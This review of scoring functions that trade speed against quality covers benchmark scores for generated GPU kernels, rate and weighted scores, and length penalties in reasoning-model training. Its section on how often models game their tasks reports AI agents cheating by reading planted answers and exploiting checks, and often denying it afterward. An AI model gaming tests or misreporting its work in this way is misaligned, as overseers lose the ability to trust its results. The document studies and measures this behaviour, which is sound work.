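Lin and colleagues responded partly by improving the checks. The evaluation now gives each run fresh copies of the inputs, tests correctness several times on random data and verifies that nobody has replaced the timing functions. They also changed the score:

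score = (*B* − *L*) ÷ ((*K* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*))

*K* is the new program's time, *B* is the baseline's time and *L* is an estimate of the shortest time the hardware allows. To find *L*, the researchers work out how many calculations the task needs and how much data it has to move. They divide each by the chip's corresponding maximum rate and take the longer of the two times.

If *L* is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a program that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, one that takes 200 scores 0.25, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A program with wrong output scores zero, however fast it is.

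The new score limits how much a single exploit can gain, because no problem can contribute more than 1. On KernelBench, by contrast, one 374-fold result among 100 problems raises the average by about 6% if the other 99 stay the same, even though the benchmark uses a geometric mean, which dampens extreme values.

The limit also helps to expose cheating. If a program finishes faster than the hardware should allow, either it skipped some work or the estimate is wrong, so Lin and colleagues treat such results as a reason to investigate. A program that returned its input unchanged would almost certainly trigger this check. The same check would catch Quick if reading a question took at least two seconds, because Quick answers in one.

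Comparing programs with the limit would miss exploits that stay slower than it. A clever, legitimate program can also beat the estimated limit by taking advantage of repeated values, because the estimate accounts for the size of the data but not its contents. But the limit is a better guide than speedup over PyTorch to how much room for improvement remains. Across the benchmark's test cases, that speedup had almost no correlation with how close a program came to the limit (0.10 on a logarithmic scale), because PyTorch's own version was sometimes close to optimal and sometimes very slow.

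### How often current models game their tasks

General benchmarks of cheating don't focus on speed, but they give some idea of how readily models take shortcuts. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked.

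Cheating rates in newer results vary widely between models. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a benchmark that puts AI agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated at a rate of 4.1%, down from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. The benchmark is small, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

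Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CHEATBENCH*, tested nine agents in ten categories of task and found higher rates. In most categories, the task made clear that the agent should do its own work, and the researchers planted a clue to where it could find the answer. For example, an agent that had to work out where someone took a photograph could find a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the clue didn't count as cheating, but trying to read the answer did. Three models appeared in both benchmarks:

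| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Opus 5.5 had a far lower rate than the other two models on both benchmarks, but which of those two was worse depended on the benchmark. Rates were much lower in an earlier test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gave 13 models tasks with more natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The highest rate was 13.9%. Most of those models were older, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference.

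Cheating rates on CheatBench also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the ten categories, including software engineering and creative writing, but cheated in 62% of attempts at mathematical research, where the clue led to a claimed proof of an open problem. Grok 4.7 cheated in every attempt in six categories, but on only 15% of software engineering tasks.

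Cheating rates also depend on the software that runs the agent and the wording of the task. Excluding one category that doesn't use agents, the average cheating rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6% when Phan and colleagues replaced Meta's own agent software with a general-purpose alternative. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when they asked the agent to demonstrate its chess ability against other players instead of asking it to beat the best chess algorithms. Telling agents not to cheat often helped, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when reminded to submit its own work.

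It is therefore hard to say whether models in general are getting better or worse. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded that models increasingly cheat on tests. Phan and colleagues also found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than several newer models, partly because the two older models found fewer of the planted clues. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models did best on Gray Swan's benchmark. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities to cheat that the researchers had planned.

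Even a low rate of cheating can matter when a speed score decides which output to keep. Gray Swan, in the report quoted by TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues for a rate very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. Choosing the fastest of several attempts makes the problem worse. If 4.1% of a model's programs skip the real work, pass the check and run faster than any program that does the work, the fastest of five independent attempts will be a cheating program 19% of the time. With 50 attempts, that rises to 88%. If only 0.8% of programs cheat this way, the figures are 4% and 33%.

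## Weighted sums and rates of quality per unit of time

Counting correct answers per minute makes halving the time worth as much as doubling the accuracy, even if nobody chose that exchange rate. Quick wins by this measure. A designer who disagrees with the exchange rate needs a formula with a parameter for how much time matters. Three such formulas are common. In each, *u* is the quality of the output and *t* is the time it took.

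weighted sum = *u* − *w* × *t*

rate score = *u* ÷ (1 + *t* ÷ *L*)

weighted product = *u* × (*t* ÷ *T*)^−*k*

In the weighted sum, *w* is the gain in quality needed to offset one extra second. A designer can set it by asking what delay would exactly cancel a known gain. If someone would wait at most six more seconds per question to raise accuracy from 90% to 97%, *w* is 0.07 ÷ 6, or about 0.012. If a right answer is worth £2 and each second of waiting costs 4p, *w* is 0.04 ÷ 2, or 0.02.

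The rate score is easier to interpret when written as *L* × *u* ÷ (*L* + *t*). It measures quality per unit of time for a system that spends *L* seconds on every task in addition to *t*, for example on loading the question and delivering the answer. *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models* uses the same kind of score for people in laboratory experiments, dividing accuracy by decision time plus the fixed time each trial takes. Where a fixed time exists, the designer can measure it and use it as *L*. Otherwise, *L* can be interpreted as the time at which an answer loses half its value. The ranking approaches that of correct answers per minute as *L* shrinks towards zero, and a ranking by quality alone as *L* grows.

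In the weighted product, *k* sets the percentage gain in quality that justifies taking twice as long. With *k* = 0.07, that gain is 5%. *T* is a reference time that scales every score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Each formula can pick any of the three policies, depending on its parameter:

| Score | Quick wins | Steady wins | Slow wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | *w* above 0.133 | *w* from 0.012 to 0.133 | *w* below 0.012 |
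| Rate score | *L* under 2.75 seconds | *L* from 2.75 to 73 seconds | *L* above 73 seconds |
| Weighted product | *k* above 0.42 | *k* from 0.08 to 0.42 | *k* below 0.08 |

The choice between a sum and a rate should depend on why delay matters. A sum fits when each second of delay does its own harm, such as trying a customer's patience or adding to a computing bill. A rate fits when a slow answer keeps the system from starting the next task, because it could have used that time to give other answers.

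For any fixed set of policies, the one with the highest quality per second, counting the fixed time, also wins under a weighted sum with *w* set to that rate. With *L* = 10, Steady achieves a quality of 0.9 every 14 seconds, or 0.064 per second, and it also wins the weighted sum at *w* = 0.064. A rate score therefore acts like a weighted sum whose *w* adjusts to what the system can currently achieve. This *w* changes if a service becomes overloaded, whereas one set by the designer stays fixed.

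### How speed makes up for poor quality

In a weighted sum, enough speed can compensate for any lack of quality. At *w* = 0.15, the three seconds that Quick saves over Steady are worth 0.45, which is more than the 0.40 it loses in accuracy. At *w* = 0.4, the saved time would be worth 1.2, which is more than Steady's accuracy of 0.9, so Quick would score higher even if all its answers were wrong.

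The sum's low score for Steady is defensible if each second of delay really is that harmful. At *w* = 0.4, Steady scores 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7, so its answers aren't worth waiting for. Even then, the sensible response would be to give no answer rather than a useless one. *w* is also often a guess, and a designer who sets it too high may get useless answers from a system that could have given good ones.

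Rates and products limit how much speed can compensate for low quality because they multiply. If quality is zero, the score is zero, however fast the system is. This protection weakens once quality is above zero. Under a rate score with *L* = 10, an instant answer of quality 0.1 beats one of quality 0.8 only if the better answer takes more than 70 seconds. If the instant answer has quality 0.5, it wins when the better answer takes more than six seconds.

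### Where to set zero quality

Quick can win under the rate score because a coin flip earns 0.5, more than half of what Steady earns. The same thing happens in the model of human decisions in *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models*. When the evidence is so noisy that thinking longer barely helps, the policy that maximises the rate comes close to guessing at once. (Real people mostly answer more cautiously than such a rate rewards, according to *Optimal or not; depends on the task*.)

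The remedy is to give zero quality to whatever guessing earns. If guessing is right a fraction *g* of the time,

*u* = (accuracy − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*)

For yes/no questions with *g* = 0.5, the three policies then have qualities of 0, 0.8 and 0.94:

| Policy | Rate score on raw accuracy (*L* = 2) | Quality above guessing | Rate score on that quality (*L* = 2) | Weighted sum on that quality (*w* = 0.3) |
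|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Steady | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.27 | −0.40 |
| Slow | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −2.06 |

With the new zero, Quick never has the highest rate. Steady has the highest rate for any *L* below about 30 seconds, and Slow does above that. Quick never has the highest weighted product either.

Quick still gets the highest score once *w* exceeds about 0.27. Moving the zero takes the same amount off every policy's score, so it can't change their order. The threshold has moved from 0.133 only because the new scale doubles every difference in quality, so *w* has to double to have the same effect. Letting the system decline to answer, at once and for a score of zero, does help, because Quick scores −*w* and declining therefore always beats it.

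A scoring rule from educational testing builds the zero into each answer. As *Accounting for individual differences in speed* describes it, a right answer earns the time left before a deadline and a wrong answer loses the same amount. A children's practice system uses this rule. With a limit of 20 seconds, a right answer after 8 seconds earns 12 points and a wrong one after 5 seconds costs 15, in the example from *A Solution to the Measurement Problem in the Idiographic Approach*. Under the same limit, Quick would average 0 points per question, Steady 12.8 and Slow 9.4. (A later section discusses how large a penalty for errors should be.)

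A system can sometimes beat random guessing without attempting the task. If 60% of the right answers were "yes", a system that always answered "yes" would be right 60% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.6 should count as zero quality. On open-ended tasks, a designer could set zero at the score that a fixed, generic reply receives.

### A test on search and answer services

An AI agent that needs a web search can often send the same request to any of several companies' services, and a fast, poor service may compete with a slower, better one. A program called a router decides which service gets the request. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (Chu, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) compares ways of scoring the services. Its routers learn from experience but get data on speed and quality only for the service they chose.

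They use the rate score with *L* = 1.5 seconds, the response time that the router is supposed to stay within. They contrast it with a weighted sum,

α × *u* − (1 − α) × *t* ÷ *L*

where α is the weight on quality and *t* ÷ *L* cannot exceed 1. In their example, one service responds instantly with a quality of 0.1 and another takes the full 1.5 seconds with a quality of 0.65. With α = 0.4, the sum gives the poor service 0.04 and the good one −0.34. The rate gives them 0.1 and 0.325.

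The example penalizes delay very heavily. With α = 0.4, a delay of 1.5 seconds lowers the sum by more than a perfect answer raises it, and with α above about 0.65 the better service would have the higher sum too. Chu and colleagues prove that for every α between 0 and 1, there is a pair of services where the faster, worse one has the higher sum but the better one has the higher rate. The possible loss of quality shrinks as α rises, and at α = 0.9 the two services in such a pair can differ in quality by at most 0.11.

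The clearest test used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several unstated steps of reasoning. The router could send each question to a language model with 7 billion parameters (64.3% accuracy), a smaller model (52.0%), or a fast service based on DuckDuckGo searches (12.3%). The researchers simulated patterns of heavy traffic, such as sudden overloads and random spikes, and ran each router 50 times on 200 requests.

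| Router | Accuracy under three traffic patterns | Average response time | Responses within 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same service | 63–66% | 1.24 seconds | 70% |
| Load-aware, with a weighted sum | 41–46% | 0.29 seconds | 100% |
| Rate score only | 56–59% | 0.45 seconds | 95% |
| Rate score with quality estimates for each question (LQM-ContextRoute) | 58–63% | 0.65 seconds | 90% |

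The load-aware router met its time limit but did worse than coin flips, because it kept sending questions to the search-based service. LQM-ContextRoute was about 17.5 percentage points more accurate on average.

Most of that gap came from a badly chosen weight. When Chu and colleagues tried five values of α, the load-aware router did best at 0.9, with an accuracy of 0.565. A weighted sum that also estimated quality for each question reached 0.589, against 0.598 for LQM-ContextRoute, at almost the same average speed. They tried no value above 0.9, so a better sum may exist.

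The rate still has a practical advantage because tuning α takes a set of questions with known answers, whereas *L* came from an existing time limit. *L* also didn't need to be exact. In a separate test with three web search services, halving or doubling *L* changed the quality score by at most 0.3 points out of 100.

StrategyQA was also an easy test of the rate, because the fast service's accuracy was close to zero. That is far below chance, presumably because many of its responses contained no usable yes or no. Chu and colleagues score raw accuracy, so a service that instantly answered by coin flip would have been a harder test. The rate would have ranked it above the best model whenever that model took more than 0.43 seconds.

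When the services are similar, the choice of formula matters little. In web search, where the two best services were within about one point of each other, the tuned sum scored 0.581 and LQM-ContextRoute scored 0.583. LQM-ContextRoute's advantage over the load-aware router came from the 106 of 200 questions on which the services differed most. It gained 4.4 points on those and lost half a point on the 85 questions where the services did equally well.

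These results come mostly from replayed data, for which the researchers recorded the services' responses in advance and simulated the response times. DuckDuckGo was fast in the simulation but was the slowest service in 270 live calls, taking more than two seconds on average. When the researchers replayed the web search test with the measured times, LQM-ContextRoute scored 0.582 and the load-aware router 0.581. In a live trial with 30 questions, LQM-ContextRoute did no better than always using the strongest service.

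The quality marks are another weak point, because they came from a model with only 1 billion parameters. In a check with two services, a router that learned from this model's marks achieved 88% to 98% of the quality it reached with marks from a 30-billion-parameter model. No one had a reason to game the marks in the experiment, so it doesn't show what would happen if companies did so to compete for traffic.

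### An exponent that needed retuning

Designers of image-recognition networks for mobile phones learned how expensive tuning can be. *MnasNet* (2018) describes an automated search that tried about 8,000 networks, trained each one briefly, timed it on a Pixel phone and scored it as

accuracy × (response time ÷ target time)^−0.07

The search timed networks on real phones because counting arithmetic operations was misleading. Two earlier networks needed almost the same number of operations, 575 and 564 million, but took 113 and 183 milliseconds. With a target of 75 milliseconds, the search found a network that took 78 and was right on 75.2% of images in a standard test. It was 1.8 times as fast as a hand-designed network that was half a percentage point less accurate.

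The designers chose the exponent after observing that doubling the response time usually raised accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. Since 1.05 × 2^−0.07 is almost exactly 1, a typical fast network and a typical slow one get the same score. They wanted this so that one search would produce several good trade-offs. But the exponent therefore reflects what networks could do at the time, not how much phone users care about speed.

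It also left the score with little to separate fast designs from slow ones, so a small change in the available networks could shift the winner's speed considerably. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) reports that small networks needed an exponent of −0.15, because their accuracy changes more steeply with response time. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, typically had to run seven searches with different exponents to get a network near their target time. They replaced the product with

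accuracy − *b* × |response time ÷ target time − 1|

which penalises a network for being too fast as well as too slow. With a target of 84 milliseconds, networks from five searches averaged 84.1, with a spread of 0.4. Under the old formula they had averaged 79.5, with a spread of 3.3. Accuracy was about the same.

If the target is four seconds per question, this score ranks Steady above Quick for any positive *b*, and above Slow once *b* exceeds about 0.05. It works for phone networks because larger ones tend to be more accurate, so a network that finishes early is probably less accurate than it could be. But a system that matched Steady's accuracy in two seconds would score lower than Steady despite being faster. The formula therefore suits tasks where speed beyond the target has no value.

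### How training can override the weight

Even a carefully chosen *w* may not have the intended effect in reinforcement learning, because the training recipe described earlier divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model writes four wrong answers to a hard question, in 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. Their rewards differ only in the time penalty, so the division cancels *w*. The fastest answer gets an advantage of about +1.3 and the slowest about −1.3, whether *w* is 1 or 0.001. Training therefore pushes the model to give wrong answers faster on questions it can't yet answer.

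More generally, the part of a combined reward that varies most can dominate training even when the designer intended other parts to matter (*Decomposer*, 2026). *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes standardising each part separately before applying the weights, so that *w* no longer cancels.

That doesn't fully solve the problem, because models also learn easy goals first. The NVIDIA team rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for staying under a length limit. One small model learned to stay within the limit in about 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell at first. With a larger model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers under either the old method or the new one, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

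### Combined scores in psychology

Psychologists often need to compare people who balance speed and accuracy differently, so they want a score that reflects ability and not caution. A designer usually does care how a system balances the two, but tests of these scores show how much the choice of weight matters.

The oldest score, inverse efficiency, divides the average time for correct answers by the share of answers that are correct. In an example from *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching*, someone who averages 600 milliseconds and makes 10% errors scores 667. Lower scores are better, so Quick would win with 2 seconds against 4.4 for Steady. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* reports that, in several experiments on judging quantities, this score mostly tracked response time, while a sum of standardised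 speed and accuracy reflected both.

Two weighted sums have become common. LISAS adds a multiple of the error rate to the average response time. BIS measures accuracy and time in standard deviations from their averages, then subtracts time from accuracy. Both take their weights from the spread of the data, but LISAS uses the spread across a person's individual answers, while BIS uses the spread across the averages for all participants and conditions.

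*On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* (Vandierendonck, 2021) used simulated data to test scores that combine speed and accuracy. The weighted sums did not change with caution when accuracy fell in proportion to each gain in speed. In more realistic simulations, where extra time brings diminishing gains in accuracy, every score changed with caution.

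Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, found mistakes in that analysis. The code used response times from wrong answers to calculate BIS and took the standard deviations from individual answers. Their own simulations included 1,000 experiments in which two conditions differed only in caution. BIS differed significantly between the conditions in 6.7% of the experiments, close to the 5% expected by chance, while LISAS did so in 85%. When they gave LISAS the same kind of standard deviation as BIS, its rate of significant differences also fell to 6.7%.

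Vandierendonck proposed LISAS, and Liesefeld and Janczyk named BIS, so both sides were testing their own scores. But the last result is hard to dismiss, because only the weight had changed. BIS also wrongly showed a difference in up to 11% of experiments under other settings.

A weight based on the spread of the data would be risky in an objective function, because it depends on which other systems are being scored. For Quick, Steady and Slow, BIS amounts to a weighted sum with *w* = 0.055, and Steady wins. Adding a fourth policy that takes a minute per question and gets 98% right increases the spread in time, which lowers *w* to 0.008. Slow then beats Steady, although neither has changed. Anyone who wanted Slow to win could enter a policy that nobody would ever use.

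## Quality gates and time budgets

A weighted sum, a rate score and a weighted product all need a number for how much time matters, and many designers would have to guess it. They may find it easier to name a limit, such as 85% accuracy or an average of five seconds per question. A limit can enter an objective function in three ways:

- With a quality gate, output that fails a quality test earns no credit for speed. Output that passes earns more the faster it arrives.
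- With a time limit, the system maximises quality among the behaviours that are fast enough.
- With a quality floor, the system minimises time among the behaviours that are good enough.

A gate usually applies to each piece of output and a floor to an average. For the three policies, where the only measure of quality is overall accuracy, a gate and a floor pick the same winner:

| Limit | Policies that meet it | Winner |
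|---|---|---|
| At least 45% right | All three | Quick |
| At least 85% right | Steady, Slow | Steady |
| At least 95% right | Slow | Slow |
| At most 3 seconds | Quick | Quick |
| At most 5 seconds | Quick, Steady | Steady |
| At most 12 seconds | All three | Slow |

The threshold doesn't have to be exact, since Steady wins under any gate above 50% and up to 90%. A gate at 45% is useless because a coin flip passes it. A gate above 97% is also useless because no policy passes it, so the score gives a system no reason to prefer Slow to Quick.

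A limit on an average is easier to game than a limit on each answer. A system that must average 85% can answer seven questions out of eight as Steady does and flip a coin on the eighth. It then averages exactly 85% in 3.6 seconds, compared with Steady's 4 seconds, but one answer in eight is worthless.

### Turning a limit into a price

Training algorithms usually raise a single number, so the designer has to build the limit into the reward. The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on breaking the limit and changes during training. For an average time budget of *B* seconds,

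score = quality − λ × (time ÷ *B* − 1)

where λ is the price. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts it:

new λ = λ + η × (average time ÷ *B* − 1), but never below zero

The price rises while the system is over budget and falls while it is under. The constant η sets how fast the price reacts.

Suppose *B* is 5 seconds, η is 0.01, λ starts at zero, and the system always follows the policy with the highest score. It begins with Slow, which takes twice the budget, so λ rises by 0.01 a round. Once λ passes 0.058, Steady scores higher than Slow. Steady takes only 4 seconds, so λ falls by 0.002 a round until Slow scores higher again. The system settles into one round of Slow for every five of Steady, which averages exactly 5 seconds and 91% accuracy. The score is still a weighted sum, but training adjusts the weight to meet the time budget the designer chose.

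Reasoning models, language models that write out their working before they answer, make a convenient test case. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the length of an answer is a rough measure of the time it takes. Much of that length is unnecessary. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut off a model's working on mathematics problems and made it answer immediately. The model still got more than 90% of its originally correct answers right with the first three-quarters of its working, and about three-quarters of them with the first half.

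Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, used a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average answer length within a token budget. They limited the average because hard questions need longer answers than easy ones. *Leash* (2025) also limits the average, but because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a limit on every answer. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead minimises length subject to a minimum level of performance, so the multiplier sets the penalty for falling below that level.

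With the formula above, Liu and colleagues' model collapsed early in training into extremely short, degenerate answers. The formula pays for every token saved, even in answers that are already within budget. In the five-second example, if λ overshot to 0.7, Quick would score 1.06 and Steady 1.04. Liu and colleagues therefore switched to a one-sided budget, which charges for going over and pays nothing for finishing under:

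cost = max(0, (length − *B*) ÷ *B*)

With λ at 0.7 and this time penalty, Quick scores 0.50, Steady 0.90 and Slow 0.27. Quick can't beat Steady at any value of λ, because neither incurs a penalty.

If the penalty λ were very high, a right answer that ran over budget could score below a short wrong answer, which scores zero. Liu and colleagues prevent this by capping λ at *B* ÷ (maximum length − *B*). With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1, and even the longest right answer scores at least zero.

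Training with that budget cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer on four mathematics tests from 5,176 tokens to 2,462. Accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. The average answer on the tests still exceeded the 2,000-token budget because the budget applied only to the training questions.

### Why rewarding brevity in every answer backfires

The simplest way to shorten answers is to subtract a length penalty from all of them, right or wrong. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a reward of this kind:

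reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − 0.3 × length ÷ maximum length

Under this formula, a right answer earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most zero, so a wrong answer can never outscore a right one. Yet during training, accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 88.8% to 68.0%, while the average answer shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561. A third of the way through, accuracy was still 86.8% and the average answer was 3,279 tokens, so the training appeared to be working.

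The damage comes from questions that the model usually gets wrong. When every answer in a group is wrong, training favours the shortest, however small the weight on length (see the previous section). If a model solves a question 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer. As the model does less working, it gets fewer answers right, so more groups are entirely wrong and the pressure to be brief grows.

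The problem with Lee and colleagues' formula is that the advantages don't shrink as the wrong answers converge in length. With two wrong answers, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so a difference of one token counts as much as a difference of a thousand. Lee and colleagues also argue that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge, which contradicts their formula.

In another of their experiments, accuracy fell to 65.8% even though the weight on wrong answers was only 0.01. This is weaker evidence than it looks, both because the printed formula, read literally, penalizes wrong answers for being short, the opposite of what the analysis assumes, and because one of two runs with no length penalty on wrong answers also collapsed. The broader pattern is more convincing, since all eight methods with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the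 six others.

Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, saw the same sequence with a fixed penalty per token. Accuracy held for about 100 training steps and then dropped sharply along with length. But when He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, penalised length in all answers, one model's answers first became shorter and later longer, mainly because its wrong answers grew. He and colleagues suspect that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to finish a valid solution.

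Rewarding length without a quality gate also fails. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) added a bonus that rose with length to make its model reason for longer. The model filled its answers with repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length, and its accuracy collapsed. The paper concluded that only correct answers should earn the bonus.

### Credit for right answers only

Making length credit depend on correctness turns the answer check into a gate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a multiplicative version that Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025. A wrong answer earns zero and a right one earns

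1 − α × *S*

where α is the strength of the discount. *S* runs from 0 for very short answers to 1 for very long ones, and equals 0.5 at the average length of the right answers to that question. A hard question that needs 8,000 tokens therefore isn't at a disadvantage against an easy one that needs 500.

Han and colleagues use a similar rule, in which the shortest correct answer to a question gets the highest reward and the longest correct answer gets a small minimum reward. They also cut the model's working short and trained it on the answers it then gave, so their results reflect these extra examples as well as the reward. Models seldom write short solutions unprompted, and a reward can't favour behaviour that never occurs.

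Giving credit only for right answers removes the incentive to fail quickly, but it doesn't guarantee stability. Of Lee and colleagues' two runs with this design, one collapsed to 59.6% accuracy. The other finished at 84.4% with 2,255 tokens and looked acceptable on the main test, but its accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell from 55.3% to 33.2%. The model had learned to write less in general, including on problems that needed written-out steps.

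The remedy is to adjust the bonus during training. It starts small and grows by 2% a step while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% a step if recent accuracy has dropped by more than two percentage points. The bonus also depends on a length budget that follows the average length of recent correct answers. The model finished at 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, and its accuracy on the olympiad problems didn't change. It still lost almost four points on the hardest fifth of the main test's difficulty scale.

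### Penalties that switch on above a threshold

Another approach penalizes length only once the model is accurate enough. In *When to Continue Thinking*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) apply a penalty to a group of answers only if the group's accuracy reaches a threshold, and the penalty grows with accuracy above it. The penalty depends on how much longer each answer is than the shortest correct answer in the group. In their main experiments the threshold was 100%, so the penalty applied only when every answer in the group was correct.

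Answers shrank most where shortening them did the least harm. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers to primary-school problems shrank by 78%, and those to problems from a hard competition by 21%. Part of this came from a phrase that Zhang and colleagues added to each question to suggest that the thinking was already finished.

Su and Cardie apply the threshold to the whole system. Their penalty per token rises when the model's accuracy on the latest batch of training questions is above a reference level and falls when it is below:

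new λ = λ + η × (accuracy − reference accuracy), but never below zero

The reference was 62%, roughly the model's accuracy before training. The penalty rose for about 50 steps, fell back to zero by about step 100 and stayed close to zero. Answers became less than half as long, while accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. The penalty still applied to wrong answers, but it turned off automatically before they became dominant.

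When η, which sets how fast the penalty adjusts, was a tenth of its normal value, the penalty fell too slowly and the model collapsed. At ten times the normal value, the penalty fluctuated because each batch contained only 64 questions, but it fell to zero as soon as accuracy dropped. For this kind of control, adjusting too fast was safer than adjusting too slowly.

### Flaws that remain in correct-only penalties

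*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses in a length penalty that applies only to right answers. One is that wrong answers distort the comparison. Suppose two of eight answers are right and each is 1,000 tokens long. Because the algorithm subtracts the average reward of all eight, it in effect compares each right answer with a length of 250 tokens and treats both as far too long.

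This weakness is probably less serious than it looks from the algebra. If the right answers have similar lengths, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect. And when Peng and colleagues removed their correction for the weakness, the model's answers to the standard mathematics problems grew from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens, whereas an excessive penalty should have shortened them.

The other weakness of a fixed penalty is that it doesn't adjust for difficulty. It penalizes long answers most, and hard questions are the ones that most need them. Peng and colleagues multiply the penalty by the share of correct answers in the group, so it nearly vanishes on questions the model rarely solves. Accuracy on a hard competition was 26.5% with this adjustment and 21.9% without it, while accuracy on the standard problems barely changed.

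He et al. question whether brevity should always earn credit, even among correct answers. They found that length mattered most on questions that a model solves between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. For these questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers and fell for shorter and longer ones. Their reward splits each group of answers into a shorter and a longer half and compares their accuracy. It penalises length if the shorter half did better, rewards length if the longer half did better, and ignores length if they tied.

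This design has no gate, and a wrong answer's length can raise or lower its score. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the two halves tie and length doesn't affect the score, so the model has no incentive to fail faster.

Published savings often compare the trained model with the original one. That exaggerates the effect of the length reward, because ordinary training for accuracy also shortened answers in most of these experiments. The table compares each method with training that rewarded accuracy alone, using models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters:

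| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided budget with a moving price (Liu and colleagues) | +1.9 | 29% |
| Credit for right answers, plus shortened examples (Han and colleagues) | +2.2 | 29% |
| Penalty only above an accuracy threshold (Zhang and colleagues) | −1.2 | 32% |
| Right answers only, scaled by difficulty (Peng and colleagues) | +0.4 | 19% |
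| Direction of the reward set for each question (He and colleagues) | +2.6 | 10% |
| Right answers only, with an adjustable bonus (Lee and colleagues) | −0.4 | 48% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They show that small models can drop a tenth to a half of their tokens with little or no loss of accuracy on mathematics. Each team tested its own method, and much larger models may respond differently.

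### A comparison on shopping searches

In August 2026, *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* described a similar approach to predicting what a shopper will search for next from recent clicks and purchases. Unlike a mathematics problem, this task has no single right answer that a program can check. The system has to run on phones, where long reasoning is slow and drains the battery.

The RecGPT-Mobile team gave each predicted search a quality score from 0 to 1. The score combined its agreement with a recorded search, its support in the shopper's behaviour, and marks from a language model with 14 billion parameters. A prediction passed the gate if its score exceeded a threshold and it had no serious fault, such as being empty or naming a product that nothing in the shopper's history supported. The team then trained the same starting model with six different rewards:

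| Reward | Quality | Predictions that passed the gate | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.5% | 48.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 64.5% | 62 |
| Quality minus a length penalty, no gate | 64.8% | 42.1% | 0 |
| Gate and fixed one-sided budget | 74.0% | 67.5% | 42 |
| The same, with a budget for each input | 75.2% | 69.0% | 24 |
| The same, with a self-adjusting price | 75.7% | 70.0% | 20 |
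| The same, with a multiplicative discount and rank protection | 78.6% | 74.0% | 14 |

Training on quality alone improved the predictions but lengthened the reasoning. With the ungated penalty, the model reached 72.8% quality with 6 tokens early in training. Stopping there would have shown almost the full gain in quality with a tenth of the reasoning. With more training, the model stopped reasoning altogether and its predictions became slightly worse than the starting model's.

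In the full design, a prediction of quality *Q* that passes the gate earns

reward = *Q* × exp(−λ × *C*), where *C* = max(0, length − *B*) ÷ *B*

The budget *B* comes from the shorter passing predictions for the same shopper, so it is small when the evidence is clear and larger when the case is hard. Suppose *B* is 20 tokens, λ is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.8. The prediction earns 0.80 with 10 or 20 tokens of reasoning, 0.62 with 30 and 0.49 with 40. The score therefore doesn't reward cutting the reasoning from 20 tokens to 10, which might delete a step that matters.

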